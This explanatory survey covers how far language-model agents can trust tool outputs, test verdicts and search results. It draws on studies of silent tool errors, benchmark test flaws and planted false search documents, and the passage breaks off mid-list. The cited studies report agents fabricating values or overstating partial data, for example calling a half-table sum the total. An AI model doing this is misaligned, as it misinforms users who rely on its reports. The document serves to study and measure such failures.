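# How reliable tool outputs, search results and test verdicts are as evidence for language-model agents

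## How an agent uses tool outputs as evidence

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, works on a task by calling software tools. The tools may search the web, query a database, edit files or run a program's tests. Whatever a tool returns, such as text, data, an error message or a test verdict, is called an observation. Observations are the model's evidence about the world, since it has nothing else to go on except its instructions and what it retained from training. Grounding means basing a claim or decision on observations instead of on the model's memory or guesswork.

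Grounding helps only to the extent that the observations are correct. A search engine can return an outdated page, a query can silently leave out half the rows, and a test suite can pass a program that is still broken. Developers also use test verdicts to train and rank models, so a wrong verdict can have effects long after the run that produced it.

### One run, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting a tool call.

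Suppose a user reports that an invoicing program crashes when a customer renews a yearly subscription on 29 February, and asks an agent to fix it. The model first requests a search of the code for the word "renew", and the observation is a list of matching lines in one file. It then asks to read that file. The returned text contains a line that adds one to the year and keeps the day and month, which produces a date that does not exist. The model requests an edit that makes the program fall back to 28 February, then requests a run of the test suite. The observation is "41 passed". With that in its prompt, the model tells the user that the bug is gone.

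Each step depends on the observation before it. If the search tool skipped a folder holding a second copy of the renewal code, the agent has fixed only one of two bugs. If none of the 41 tests involves a leap day, the last observation has no bearing on the crash. In a similar example from the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, an agent runs a failing test suite, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports success to the user based on the second run.

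Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, write each step of such a run as a triple (c, a, o) of the model's reasoning, its action and the resulting observation. They argue that a small early error can spread through all the later triples while every step still looks sensible by itself. Their position paper doesn't estimate how often this happens, but errors can spread this way because each new prompt contains the old observations. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long run approaches the limit, Codex and Anthropic's agent both replace older material with a summary. The model may then be working from a summary of an observation, without the details the summary left out unless the agent calls the tool again.

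### Within a run and across runs

Within a run, an observation changes the agent's next action but not the model's parameters, and a new run starts without the old prompt. An observation can therefore affect later runs only if something saves it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), an early framework for describing agents, separates external actions, which return observations, from internal "learning" actions, such as writing to a memory.

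In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier (any program or model that judges whether the work is correct) scores the model's attempts. Training then makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely, whether or not they deserved the score.

An agent can also learn from failure by storing notes, which takes less compute than changing the model itself. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a short self-criticism after each failed attempt and read it before the next one. This raised scores on several benchmarks of the time, but it assumes that the agent can work out why it failed. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined logs of a Reflexion agent built on GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, doing household chores in a text simulator. In 16 of the 50 environments where the agent wrote notes, it mostly repeated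 earlier notes almost word for word, and none of the 121 notes from those 16 named the object that the task was about. When told to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, for example, it wrote 14 notes about a tomato and a microwave. After the researchers erased the notes, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, though it had previously needed seven attempts for one and eight for the other. It failed the other 14 within ten attempts even without notes, so most of those failures had another cause.

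Newer models still let some chance outcomes influence later choices. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave 11 models a choice between two interchangeable tools, with a long record of how often each had worked. In the previous run, the better tool had failed by chance and the model had written a lesson about it. A fresh session of the same model, given the full record, then chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs if it read that lesson and in 0.4% if it read an irrelevant note. The effect was much smaller when the record included a statement that failures were independent, and five of the 11 models showed little effect.

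A lucky success can do the same. *Hippo* (2026) describes a web agent that stored the lesson "return N/A" from a task where that happened to be the expected answer. On three related tasks, it retrieved the lesson, answered N/A and failed all eight attempts at each. A later version of the system stored a proper procedure and succeeded every time, but its developers had changed two things at once, so the improvement can't be credited to either change alone. Notes also use tokens that could go towards more steps. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain agent given more steps for roughly the same budget matched or beat three methods of storing experience on average.

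A leaderboard score is an average of verdicts over many tasks, and people act on it. OpenAI explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that such results inform its decisions about deployment and safety.

### Ways for an observation to be wrong

A loud error comes with an error message or a status code. A silent error is a call that appears to succeed but returns wrong, partial or outdated content. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a calculator. If the model types "15 x 58" where the calculator expects an asterisk, it gets an error message and can correct the input. If the calculator is broken and returns 21 for (2 + 3) × 5, nothing marks the result as wrong, and the models in the study often copied such results.

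Sun and colleagues trace wrong outputs to the tool's input, the context in which it works, or the tool itself. For example, a well-formed but ambiguous search query is a faulty input that triggers no error message. They count an output as an error only if it is far enough from the truth to hurt the task. If a robot mistakes a tomato for an apple, the mistake counts when its task concerns the tomato, but not when the task involves neither fruit.

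The effect of a wrong test verdict depends on whether it accepts wrong work (a false positive) or rejects correct work (a false negative). Shinn and colleagues preferred false negatives in their system, where the agent wrote its own tests. After a false negative, the agent keeps working and may notice that the test is wrong, but after a false positive it stops and submits a broken program. False negatives lose this advantage in training or on a leaderboard, where the verdict is usually final.

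Errors also differ in whether they average out over repeated calls. A random error varies from one call to the next, as when a test fails because a server was briefly slow. A test that can both pass and fail on the same code is called flaky, and running it several times shows how often it does each. A systematic error recurs whenever the same conditions do, as when a test checks for the wrong date. Memory can turn a random error into a systematic one, because if an agent records a one-off failure as a lesson, that lesson biases every later run in which the agent reads it.

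An observation can be repeatable, well formed or correct, and these three properties are easy to confuse. None of them implies another, as three examples involving calculators and clocks show.

| Observation | Repeatable | Well formed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken calculator always returns 21 for (2 + 3) × 5 | yes | yes | no |
| A clock returns the current time in the expected format | no | yes | yes |
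| A calculator always returns "twenty-five" where the program expects digits | yes | no | yes |

Software can check an output's form against a definition and test repeatability by making the same call twice under the same conditions. Checking correctness requires something to compare the output with.

### How a SWE-bench-style task is built

Much of the evidence about test verdicts comes from one family of benchmarks. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the first, *SWE-bench*, from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users report bugs or request features in "issues". Programmers respond with "pull requests", proposed changes to the code that the project's maintainers may merge. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files.

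Each surviving pull request becomes a task with five parts:

- the text of the issue
- a snapshot of the whole repository just before the change
- the reference patch, which is the programmer's own change to the code and serves as the known correct solution
- tests that fail on the snapshot and pass once the reference patch is in place ("fail-to-pass")
- tests that pass both before and after ("pass-to-pass"), which guard against breaking something that used to work

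The researchers sorted the tests by running them once before and once after applying the reference patch. They discarded tasks in which installation failed or no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The agent receives the issue and the snapshot. It does not see the tests that decide its score, but it can run the repository's existing tests or write its own. When it has finished, the evaluation program starts from a clean copy of the snapshot, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. Every listed test has to pass, so a patch that fixes most of the bug scores the same as no patch. Later benchmarks have largely kept this design. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 of the originals, and SWE-bench Pro has longer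 and harder tasks.

The validation step runs the tests on only two versions of the code. At least one test must fail on the untouched snapshot, and the listed tests must pass with the reference patch. This doesn't show whether a different correct solution would pass or a plausible wrong one would fail. Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove tasks whose tests use names that only the reference patch introduces, but one got through. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the tests for a task from the project pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so many valid solutions fail. The evaluation also runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so it misses damage that other test files would have caught.

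### What a verdict is worth

The strength of a test verdict as evidence about a patch depends on how often correct patches pass and how often incorrect ones do. If half of 1,000 patches are correct, and a test suite passes 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones, then 475 correct patches and 150 incorrect ones pass. A pass therefore raises the probability that a patch is correct from 0.5 to 475/625, or 0.76. Of the 375 patches that fail, 25 are correct, so a failure lowers the probability to about 0.07.

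This is Bayes' rule, which is shorter when stated in odds. The odds after the verdict equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For a pass, the ratio is 0.95/0.30, a little over 3. For a failure, it is 0.05/0.70, or 1/14. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass because this suite seldom rejects right patches. If a stricter suite rejected 40% of right patches, a failure would lower the probability that the patch is right only to 0.36.

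The probability that a patch is right before testing matters as much as the test. On a hard task where only one patch in ten is right, a pass from the original suite raises the probability to 0.26, so the patch is still probably wrong. The share of wrong patches that pass can also change, because an agent that keeps editing until the visible tests pass selects for any patch that passes them, right or wrong. If 60% of its wrong patches passed, a pass would raise the probability from 0.5 to only 0.61.

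The phrase "false positive rate" can mean the share of wrong patches that pass or the share of passing patches that are wrong. In the first example, these are 30% and 24%. Shinn and colleagues report the second rate for tests their agent wrote for itself on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems of which GPT-4 alone solved about 80%. On HumanEval, 1.4% of the solutions that passed were wrong. On MBPP it was 16.3%, not far below the roughly 20% that GPT-4 alone got wrong, so a pass gave the agent little new information. A failure was also weak evidence, since 59% of the MBPP solutions that failed the agent's tests were correct. Their method raised accuracy on HumanEval to 91% and lowered it on MBPP to 77%.

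Rerunning a deterministic test suite gives an agent no new evidence, because the verdict is the same whenever the code and its environment are the same. A patch that has passed once will pass again whether it is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio for a repeat pass is 1, and the probability in the first example stays at 0.76 however often the agent repeats the run. If the runs were independent, a second pass would raise that probability to 0.91 and a third to 0.97. Repetition does help with a flaky test, where it reduces the random part of the error. Otherwise the agent needs a different test, one whose mistakes do not coincide with those of the first. For the invoicing program, a single new test that renews a subscription on 29 February would provide more evidence than a hundred repeat runs of the same 41 tests.

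## Tool calls that succeed but return wrong data

When a tool returns an error message, agents usually retry the call, try another tool or tell the user what went wrong. Silent errors, where the call succeeds but returns wrong data, are more dangerous because the agent often accepts the data as correct and bases its answer on them. In 2026, several research groups measured the difference by breaking tools on purpose and recording what agents did next.

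Silent errors also occur in ordinary services. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) covers 15 public services that supply research data to other programs. Eleven of them returned a well-formed but wrong result in response to at least one plausible mistake in a request. They ignored a misnamed filter, dropped a filter value that contained a typo, or cut a page of results short. For example, if an agent wants papers from 2024 but gets the name of the year filter wrong, a service that ignores unknown filters returns papers from every year with a success status code. The count of 11 doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes.

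### The broken calculator

Sun and colleagues used a broken calculator in an early test of how far models trust their tools. They generated 300 arithmetic problems, each with three whole numbers and two operations, and gave five models of the time a calculator result for each problem. The broken calculator's results had one wrong digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. The models could solve many of the problems unaided, so the researchers could measure whether a broken calculator was worse than none.

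| Model | Best accuracy without a calculator | With a working calculator | With a broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the damage, because the first column gives each model's best score from three ways of asking. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning in both conditions, GPT-3.5's score still fell from 79.7% without the broken calculator to 46% with it. GPT-4's fell only from 89% to 86%, and Gemini 1.5 did slightly better with the broken calculator. Adding a sentence warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's score from 46% to 81%.

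Errors in arithmetic are relatively easy to detect because a model can work out the answer itself and compare. It can't recompute a customer's bank balance or the number of boxes in a warehouse, so it has to rely on clues in the tool's output or make another call.

### How much an error message matters

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts from fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a stock level, and made sure that the tool never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's output couldn't support or gave a false reason for withholding one. When the tool returned a server error or a timeout, none of the 172 responses was dishonest. When it reported success but put "[REDACTED]" where the value belonged, 45.3% were dishonest. The rate was 23.3% when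 the output contained unreadable characters and 3.5% when it broke off before the value.

So a success status does not always mislead the model. It handled an obvious gap well but did badly when a placeholder appeared where the answer should be. The 45.3% also includes responses that only repeated the placeholder as if it were the value, which mislead a user much less than an invented balance does.

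In this experiment the model had nothing to do except answer one question. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put the faults inside longer tasks. The study used 24 tasks from an existing benchmark with simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel booking system. Six models worked on them in 1,920 trials. Some trials had no fault, and the others had one of four:

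- a call timed out
- a tool became unavailable
- a tool rejected a call as if one of its parameters had a new name
- a call succeeded but returned altered data, such as a number 20 to 60% off or a list with an item missing

Only the altered data came without an error message. Each fault occurred once, usually early in the task. A separate model then read the tool's result and the agent's next message, without being told whether there had been a fault, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% of trials with altered data, and 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked properly.

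The three loud errors produced almost identical rates, from 91.2% to 91.6%, although they call for different responses. This suggests that the agents reacted more to the presence of an error message than to what had gone wrong. To notice a silent error, an agent has to compare the data with something else it knows. It might see that the fuel level is higher than the tank can hold, or that a list is shorter than it was a few steps ago.

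The 26.8% measures how often agents react this way for reasons unrelated to a fault. If unrelated complaints are just as common when the data are wrong, some of the 58.8% are coincidences, and the agents caught about 44% of the silent errors and 88% of the loud ones. The judging model was also imperfect, agreeing with a human's labels in 86% of the trials that both had coded.

### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

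Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the simulated services ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Because models make partly random choices, even two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so recovery rates should be compared with 63.3% rather than 100%. The recovery rate was 59.6% after timeouts, 59.2% after renamed parameters and 60.4% after silent errors, all too close to 63.3% to show a clear effect. It fell to 39.9% after a tool became unavailable, the only fault that a retry could not undo.

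Silent errors look almost harmless by this measure because it leaves out what the agent tells the user. An agent that passes on a wrong fuel reading misinforms the user but doesn't change the simulated car's state. Overall, agents recovered about as often when they noticed the fault (55.6%) as when they didn't (55.7%). But that comparison mixes silent errors, which are hard to notice but easy to recover from by this measure, with missing tools, which are the reverse. Within each type of fault, agents that noticed recovered somewhat more often, though part of the difference came from some models being better at both noticing and recovering.

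An earlier study, *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It removed a necessary tool from 575 tasks and asked each model whether it had the right tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the problem in 70% of cases and GPT-4o in 6%, yet they completed similar shares of the tasks, 25% and 28% respectively.

After a fault, agents in Kraishan's trials called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the fault, but they usually changed the arguments. Exact repetition occurred in less than 2% of cases. A missing tool or a renamed parameter added between one and two steps on average, and the other two faults added about half a step.

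### Partial results

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured whether the agent's final answer was right, which Kraishan's recovery score leaves out. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, has 30 tasks that use real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers designed another route to the answer for every task, then introduced nine kinds of fault. They ran agents built on four models, for a total of 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

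A judging model compared each final answer with the known correct one. The researchers called an answer fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values as fact. They called it an "honest failure" if the agent reported that the data were unavailable, but also if it gave no result at all, which makes the label a little generous. The table shows all four models and six of the nine faults.

| Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
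|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Model: Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| Model: Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Model: DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Model: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Fault: partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Fault: malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fault: timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Fault: login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
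| Fault: database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Fault: permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Every model fabricated most when a tool returned partial results. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them correctly but reported the sum, $32,000, as total revenue "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a slightly misleading name for this error, since the agent's only unsupported claim was that it had all the rows.

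The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was applied, it left the result unchanged, for example when the query returned a single row that couldn't be shortened. After a denied permission, agents seldom found the answer but usually admitted that they hadn't. They still fabricated in 15.3% of those runs, whereas Sethi and colleagues saw no dishonest responses after loud errors. A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong after the error message, including through ordinary mistakes unrelated to the fault.

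Kaynar and colleagues concluded that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their figures support this only weakly, because the fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model 3.8%. More convincing is a controlled comparison on 27 tasks, in which the researchers broke the same call at the same point each time and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, about 20% after a valid but empty one, and 16.0% after a refusal, which told them that the data were unavailable. With DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 25% after partial data to zero after a refusal. With Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, it barely changed, from 37% to 33%.

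The researchers call their explanation "silent ingestion": the agent accepts faulty data when it first sees them, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases the rest of its work on them. The rival explanation is that repeated failures lead agents to invent answers. A partial or malformed result reached the agent in 609 runs. In 554 of them, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Fabrication after so few retries counts against the rival explanation, at least for these faults.

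Kaynar and colleagues don't show that retrying would have helped. The faults were persistent, so a second call would have returned degraded data again, and only 55 runs included more than one repeat. They also report that agents fabricated less when they had retried a visibly failing call three or more times (7.0% of runs) than when they had done so at most once (20.7%). But a partial result never visibly fails, so runs with partial results fall into the low-retry group almost automatically, and the controlled comparison is better evidence for silent ingestion. An instruction never to invent data reduced fabrication after several kinds of error message but not after partial results, which also hints that the agents didn't realise anything was missing.

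### Checking an answer and still getting it wrong

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, test agents on ToxicBench, a benchmark of questions about small tables. A program between the agent and its tools alters some of the results. For example, if Store B had the highest revenue, the agent might see that amount next to Store A's name. The tables themselves stay unchanged, so Tao and Yin could run every task with and without the alteration and attribute the difference to it.

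GPT-5.4 mini attempted 118 tasks in three agent frameworks, which are software packages for building agents. When some tool results were altered, its success rate fell from 92–99% to 59–67%, a drop of 26 to 39 points depending on the framework. The lower rates include runs in which the agent never received an altered result, which made up 14 to 26% of the total. In 27 to 53% of the runs where it did receive one, the agent adopted the wrong answer without checking or remarking on it.

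Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more resistant to the altered data on a smaller set of 58 tasks. Averaged over the same frameworks, its success on numerical questions fell from 99% to 78%, while GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 99% to 49%. The main tables have only 3 to 12 rows, so an agent can read them in full and check them much more easily than a real database. But the researchers designed the alterations to change the answer, and many natural errors wouldn't.

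Tao and Yin also recorded separately whether an agent checked a result and whether it adopted the right answer. A check counted only if the agent obtained fresh, relevant evidence, for example by recomputing a total from the rows. In one experiment the alterations could recur, so a check could also return wrong data. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made such a check and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check returned altered data, so the agent was misled despite taking reasonable care. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, though not necessarily data that settled the question.

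A further experiment controlled what the check returned. It used 24 questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered wrongly after seeing altered results. The questions were about three public datasets, on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. The model then either reviewed its answer or started again, with a fresh tool result in both cases. It gave the right answer in 95 of 96 attempts when the fresh result was correct, and in none of 96 when the result contained the same error as before. In the attempts with wrong results, it never successfully made a different query that could have exposed the error.

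The model also did better when a result contradicted itself. The tool gave each number in three formats. The model got 20 of the 24 questions right on its first attempt when only one format was wrong, and none when all three were wrong in the same way.

Some damaged results contain enough information for a reader to work out the answer, and models often fail on these too. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) includes 144 cases in which parts of a tool's output are missing. A person who examined 60 of them judged the answer at least partly recoverable in 68.3%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 27.8% of all 144. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes answers that were only partly recoverable, but they suggest that missing information explains only some of the failures.

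### Stronger models and warnings

Of these experiments, *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested the strongest models. It covered nine, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a benchmark of 400 artificial tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task runs separately with no fault, with a loud fault and with a silent fault, such as a negative number of items in stock. The faults can be temporary or permanent.

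Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks without faults, 49% when a tool returned an error message on its first call, and under 6% when the tool returned wrong data on its first call. In both fault conditions the tool worked after the first call, so the agent could have fixed the fault by retrying, but after wrong data it had no sign that it needed to.

Models did considerably better when the prompt warned them of possible tool failures and outlined ways to recover. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 28% of tasks with a temporary silent fault, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate rose from 7% to 43%. Even with the warning, the nine models' average recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower after silent faults than after loud ones.

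Kraishan later tried a shorter instruction, telling the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. It had no measurable effect. Agents treated 60.6% of silent errors as a problem without the instruction and 59.6% with it. This part of the study covered only Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning, so it can't rule out an effect on other models. Unlike the instruction Zhu and colleagues used, Kraishan's named no particular failure and suggested no response. Sun and colleagues got a large improvement from a general warning, but their models had a single result to examine and no wider task to keep track of.

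Recovery from faults seems to improve slowly with model size. Among the six models with downloadable weights in Zhu and colleagues' study, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success without faults but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. Six models are weak evidence for a trend, and these came from several developers and differ in much more than size. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark with faults that agents can recover from, failures came more from poor diagnosis and ineffective recovery than from too few tool calls or too small a budget. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models than any in these studies, so the exact rates may already be out of date for the best agents.

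### Whether reasoning helps

Two of the studies appear to disagree about whether reasoning helps agents handle faulty tool results. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated faulty results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered at about the same rate. Kaynar and colleagues removed the chain of thought from all four of their agents, so that each produced its next action directly. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% after partial results.

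Kraishan's study compared a lot of reasoning with a little, because its prompt told every model to work step by step and the ordinary models could write down their thoughts between calls. Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none. Quite possibly, a few sentences about a result help an agent spot a problem and thousands more words add nothing.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. Kaynar and colleagues scored only the final answer, while Kraishan's judging model looked at what the agent wrote after the faulty result. An agent that spotted the fault and changed course without comment would therefore count as not having noticed. This could explain part of Kraishan's result, since the reasoning models did change course more often. Kraishan's 9.3 points also cover all four faults, three of them loud, so they don't show how reasoning affects the detection of silent errors.

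Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model in both studies, and their results for it conflict only weakly. Its reasoning version noticed faults 6.2 points less often in matched trials, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Kraishan analysed all of the model's trials with faults. The clearest drop, 16.6 points, came from the Qwen3 pair, which Kaynar and colleagues didn't test. The difference was small in the DeepSeek pair, where the reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

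Sun and colleagues had already found that step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on older models. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with the broken calculator from 23% to 46%. When the task was only to accept or reject the calculator's result, reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 79% to 70% and raised GPT-4's from 92% to 96%. Most of the mistakes with reasoning happened when a model miscopied the equation and then rejected a correct result.

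The two newer studies agree that reasoning did not lead to more correct outcomes after a fault. Kaynar and colleagues' agents were right in 45.6% of runs with a chain of thought and 45.5% without, but the agents that reasoned reported failure more often and gave fewer wrong answers. That is a good reason to let an agent write something about a result before acting on it. The evidence gives no reason to expect a reasoning model to notice more faults than an ordinary model that already writes about results before acting. A study to settle this would have to vary the amount of reasoning in a single model, use only silent errors, and score both the model's remarks and its final answers.

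## Search results as evidence

A wrong number from a database query usually comes from a fault in the tool or the request. A search engine, however, can work correctly and still return a false page, because it finds documents without checking whether they are accurate. An agent that searches the web therefore has to judge each page as well as the tool that found it.

### From query to answer

A search starts when the agent writes a query. The search engine ranks the matching pages and returns a short extract, or snippet, from each of the top few. The agent may then open some of the pages before it writes an answer.

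The query and the ranking determine which pages the agent sees. An agent often receives only the first five or ten results, with no sign that a better page ranked eleventh or was missed because it used different words. The choice of search engine matters a great deal. In one experiment from *DRNoise* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, GPT-5.4 answered 81 of 100 questions correctly when the search engine matched documents by meaning, but only 23 when it matched the same documents by keywords.

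A search snippet can leave out the line that matters. Suppose a delivery log lists three punctual shipments followed by a late one. An agent that sees only the first three lines may conclude that the supplier is always on time. To rule out a late shipment, it needs to see the whole log or at least be told that there are no other entries.

Opening the page doesn't help if the page is outdated. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, examined the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. One summary gave about 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars ceremony, but the cited page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. A summary can also misstate a page that is correct. Another summary described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

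Several pages can also repeat one mistake. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) describes how the AI search engine Perplexity reported a September 2025 Google ranking update that never happened. Perplexity cited two marketing agencies' blog posts, which the article's author judged to be AI-generated, and other AI search tools repeated the story. The author's working theory is that automated sites copy invented details from each other until a false claim has many citations. If the second blog merely copied the first, it would contain the claim whether or not the update was real, so it adds no evidence, just as rerunning a deterministic test suite adds none. A second blog whose writer had checked the claim with Google would be much stronger evidence.

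### One false document among true records

*DRNoise* tests what agents do when a search returns both true and false information. It has 100 questions for deep research agents, which run many searches and combine the results into an answer or a report. One question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single true document contains the answer. The agent can work it out either from a supplier directory, certificate expiry dates and delivery records, or from payment records and the times lorries reached the gate.

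The researchers run each question twice on a fixed collection of documents. In the "clean" run, the collection contains the records for both routes and many unrelated documents. In the "noisy" run, the researchers add one document that directly gives a wrong answer. For the supplier question, it is a short trade-press review that names a different company as having met both conditions. Nothing else in the collection changes, so any consistent loss of accuracy comes from the added document.

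Five models answered the questions using the same agent program, which returned five snippets per search and allowed up to 100 steps. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows how often a model switched to the planted answer, counting only questions it had answered correctly in the clean condition.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Drop in points | Switched to the planted answer |
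|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

The four models that did well on the clean questions lost between 66 and 88 points. Qwen3-32B lost only 7, but it could answer few of the questions to begin with, so its small loss isn't evidence of robustness. Accuracy on the clean questions is also a poor guide to how easily a false document misleads a model. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on those questions, yet MiMo switched to the planted answer considerably more often.

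The result isn't specific to one agent program or type of search engine. When GPT-5.4 ran in a different program, MiroFlow, its accuracy fell from 70% to 22%. This drop was smaller, but MiroFlow had only one run and a different search budget, so the difference doesn't show that MiroFlow is safer. With keyword search, GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer on all 23 questions it had got right.

In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent found the false document and at least one relevant true record for every noisy question. But it searched an average of 4.5 times per question, compared with 7.1 in the clean condition. It also found all the records of at least one route for only 16 questions, compared with 45 in the clean condition. The agent didn't always need a complete route, since it answered 81 clean questions correctly, but the ready-made answer seems to have led it to stop searching early.

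### Finding a refutation and using it

An agent can repeat a false answer because it never found the evidence against it, or because it found that evidence and didn't act on it. *DRNoise* separates the two with a formula:

d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

Here d is the probability that the agent gives the planted answer, and r is the probability that it finds a refutation before it stops searching. The agent gives the planted answer with probability δ₀ if it finds no refutation and δ₁ if it finds one. The formula covers only the planted answer, so an agent that rejects it can still give another wrong answer.

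Suppose r = 0.4, δ₀ = 0.9 and δ₁ = 0.3. The agent finds no refutation in 60% of runs and gives the planted answer in 90% of those, which contributes 0.54 to d. It finds a refutation in the other 40% but still gives the planted answer in 30% of those, which contributes 0.12. The total is d = 0.66. The next table changes one term at a time.

| Change in the agent's behaviour | r | δ₀ | δ₁ | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
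| None | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| It searches until it finds a refutation more often | **0.8** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| It declines to answer more often when it can't confirm a claim | 0.4 | **0.5** | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| It gives more weight to a refutation it has found | 0.4 | 0.9 | **0.1** | 0.58 |

These numbers are illustrative, because the researchers did not estimate the three terms. In this example, the remedies depend on each other. Weighing refutations better helps little if the agent seldom finds any, but with r at 0.8, the same improvement would lower d from 0.42 to 0.26. If an agent ignored refutations altogether, δ₁ would equal δ₀ and longer searches would make no difference.

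Allowing an agent more searches doesn't necessarily raise r. If a refutation takes four further searches and the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each one, it completes all four with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, even if it is allowed 100 searches.

The researchers examined three failed runs in detail, chosen to show different kinds of failure. In one, the agent stopped after two searches, before it had retrieved enough records to settle the question. In another, it had to find a branch with a working battery, and it chose the planted answer even though a record it had retrieved listed that branch's battery as under maintenance. In the third, which concerned punctual suppliers, the agent searched nine times, more than in the clean condition. It found a record of a shipment due at 11:30 that arrived at 12:06, but still named the late supplier. More searching might have helped in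 the first run, but in the other two the agent already had the evidence it needed to reject the answer.

Several experiments with GPT-5.4 made the evidence easier to find or urged the agent to check it. Without any help, the agent got 12 of the 100 noisy questions right in the comparison run.

- When the researchers replaced one of the two routes with a report that gave the true answer directly, it got 63 right.
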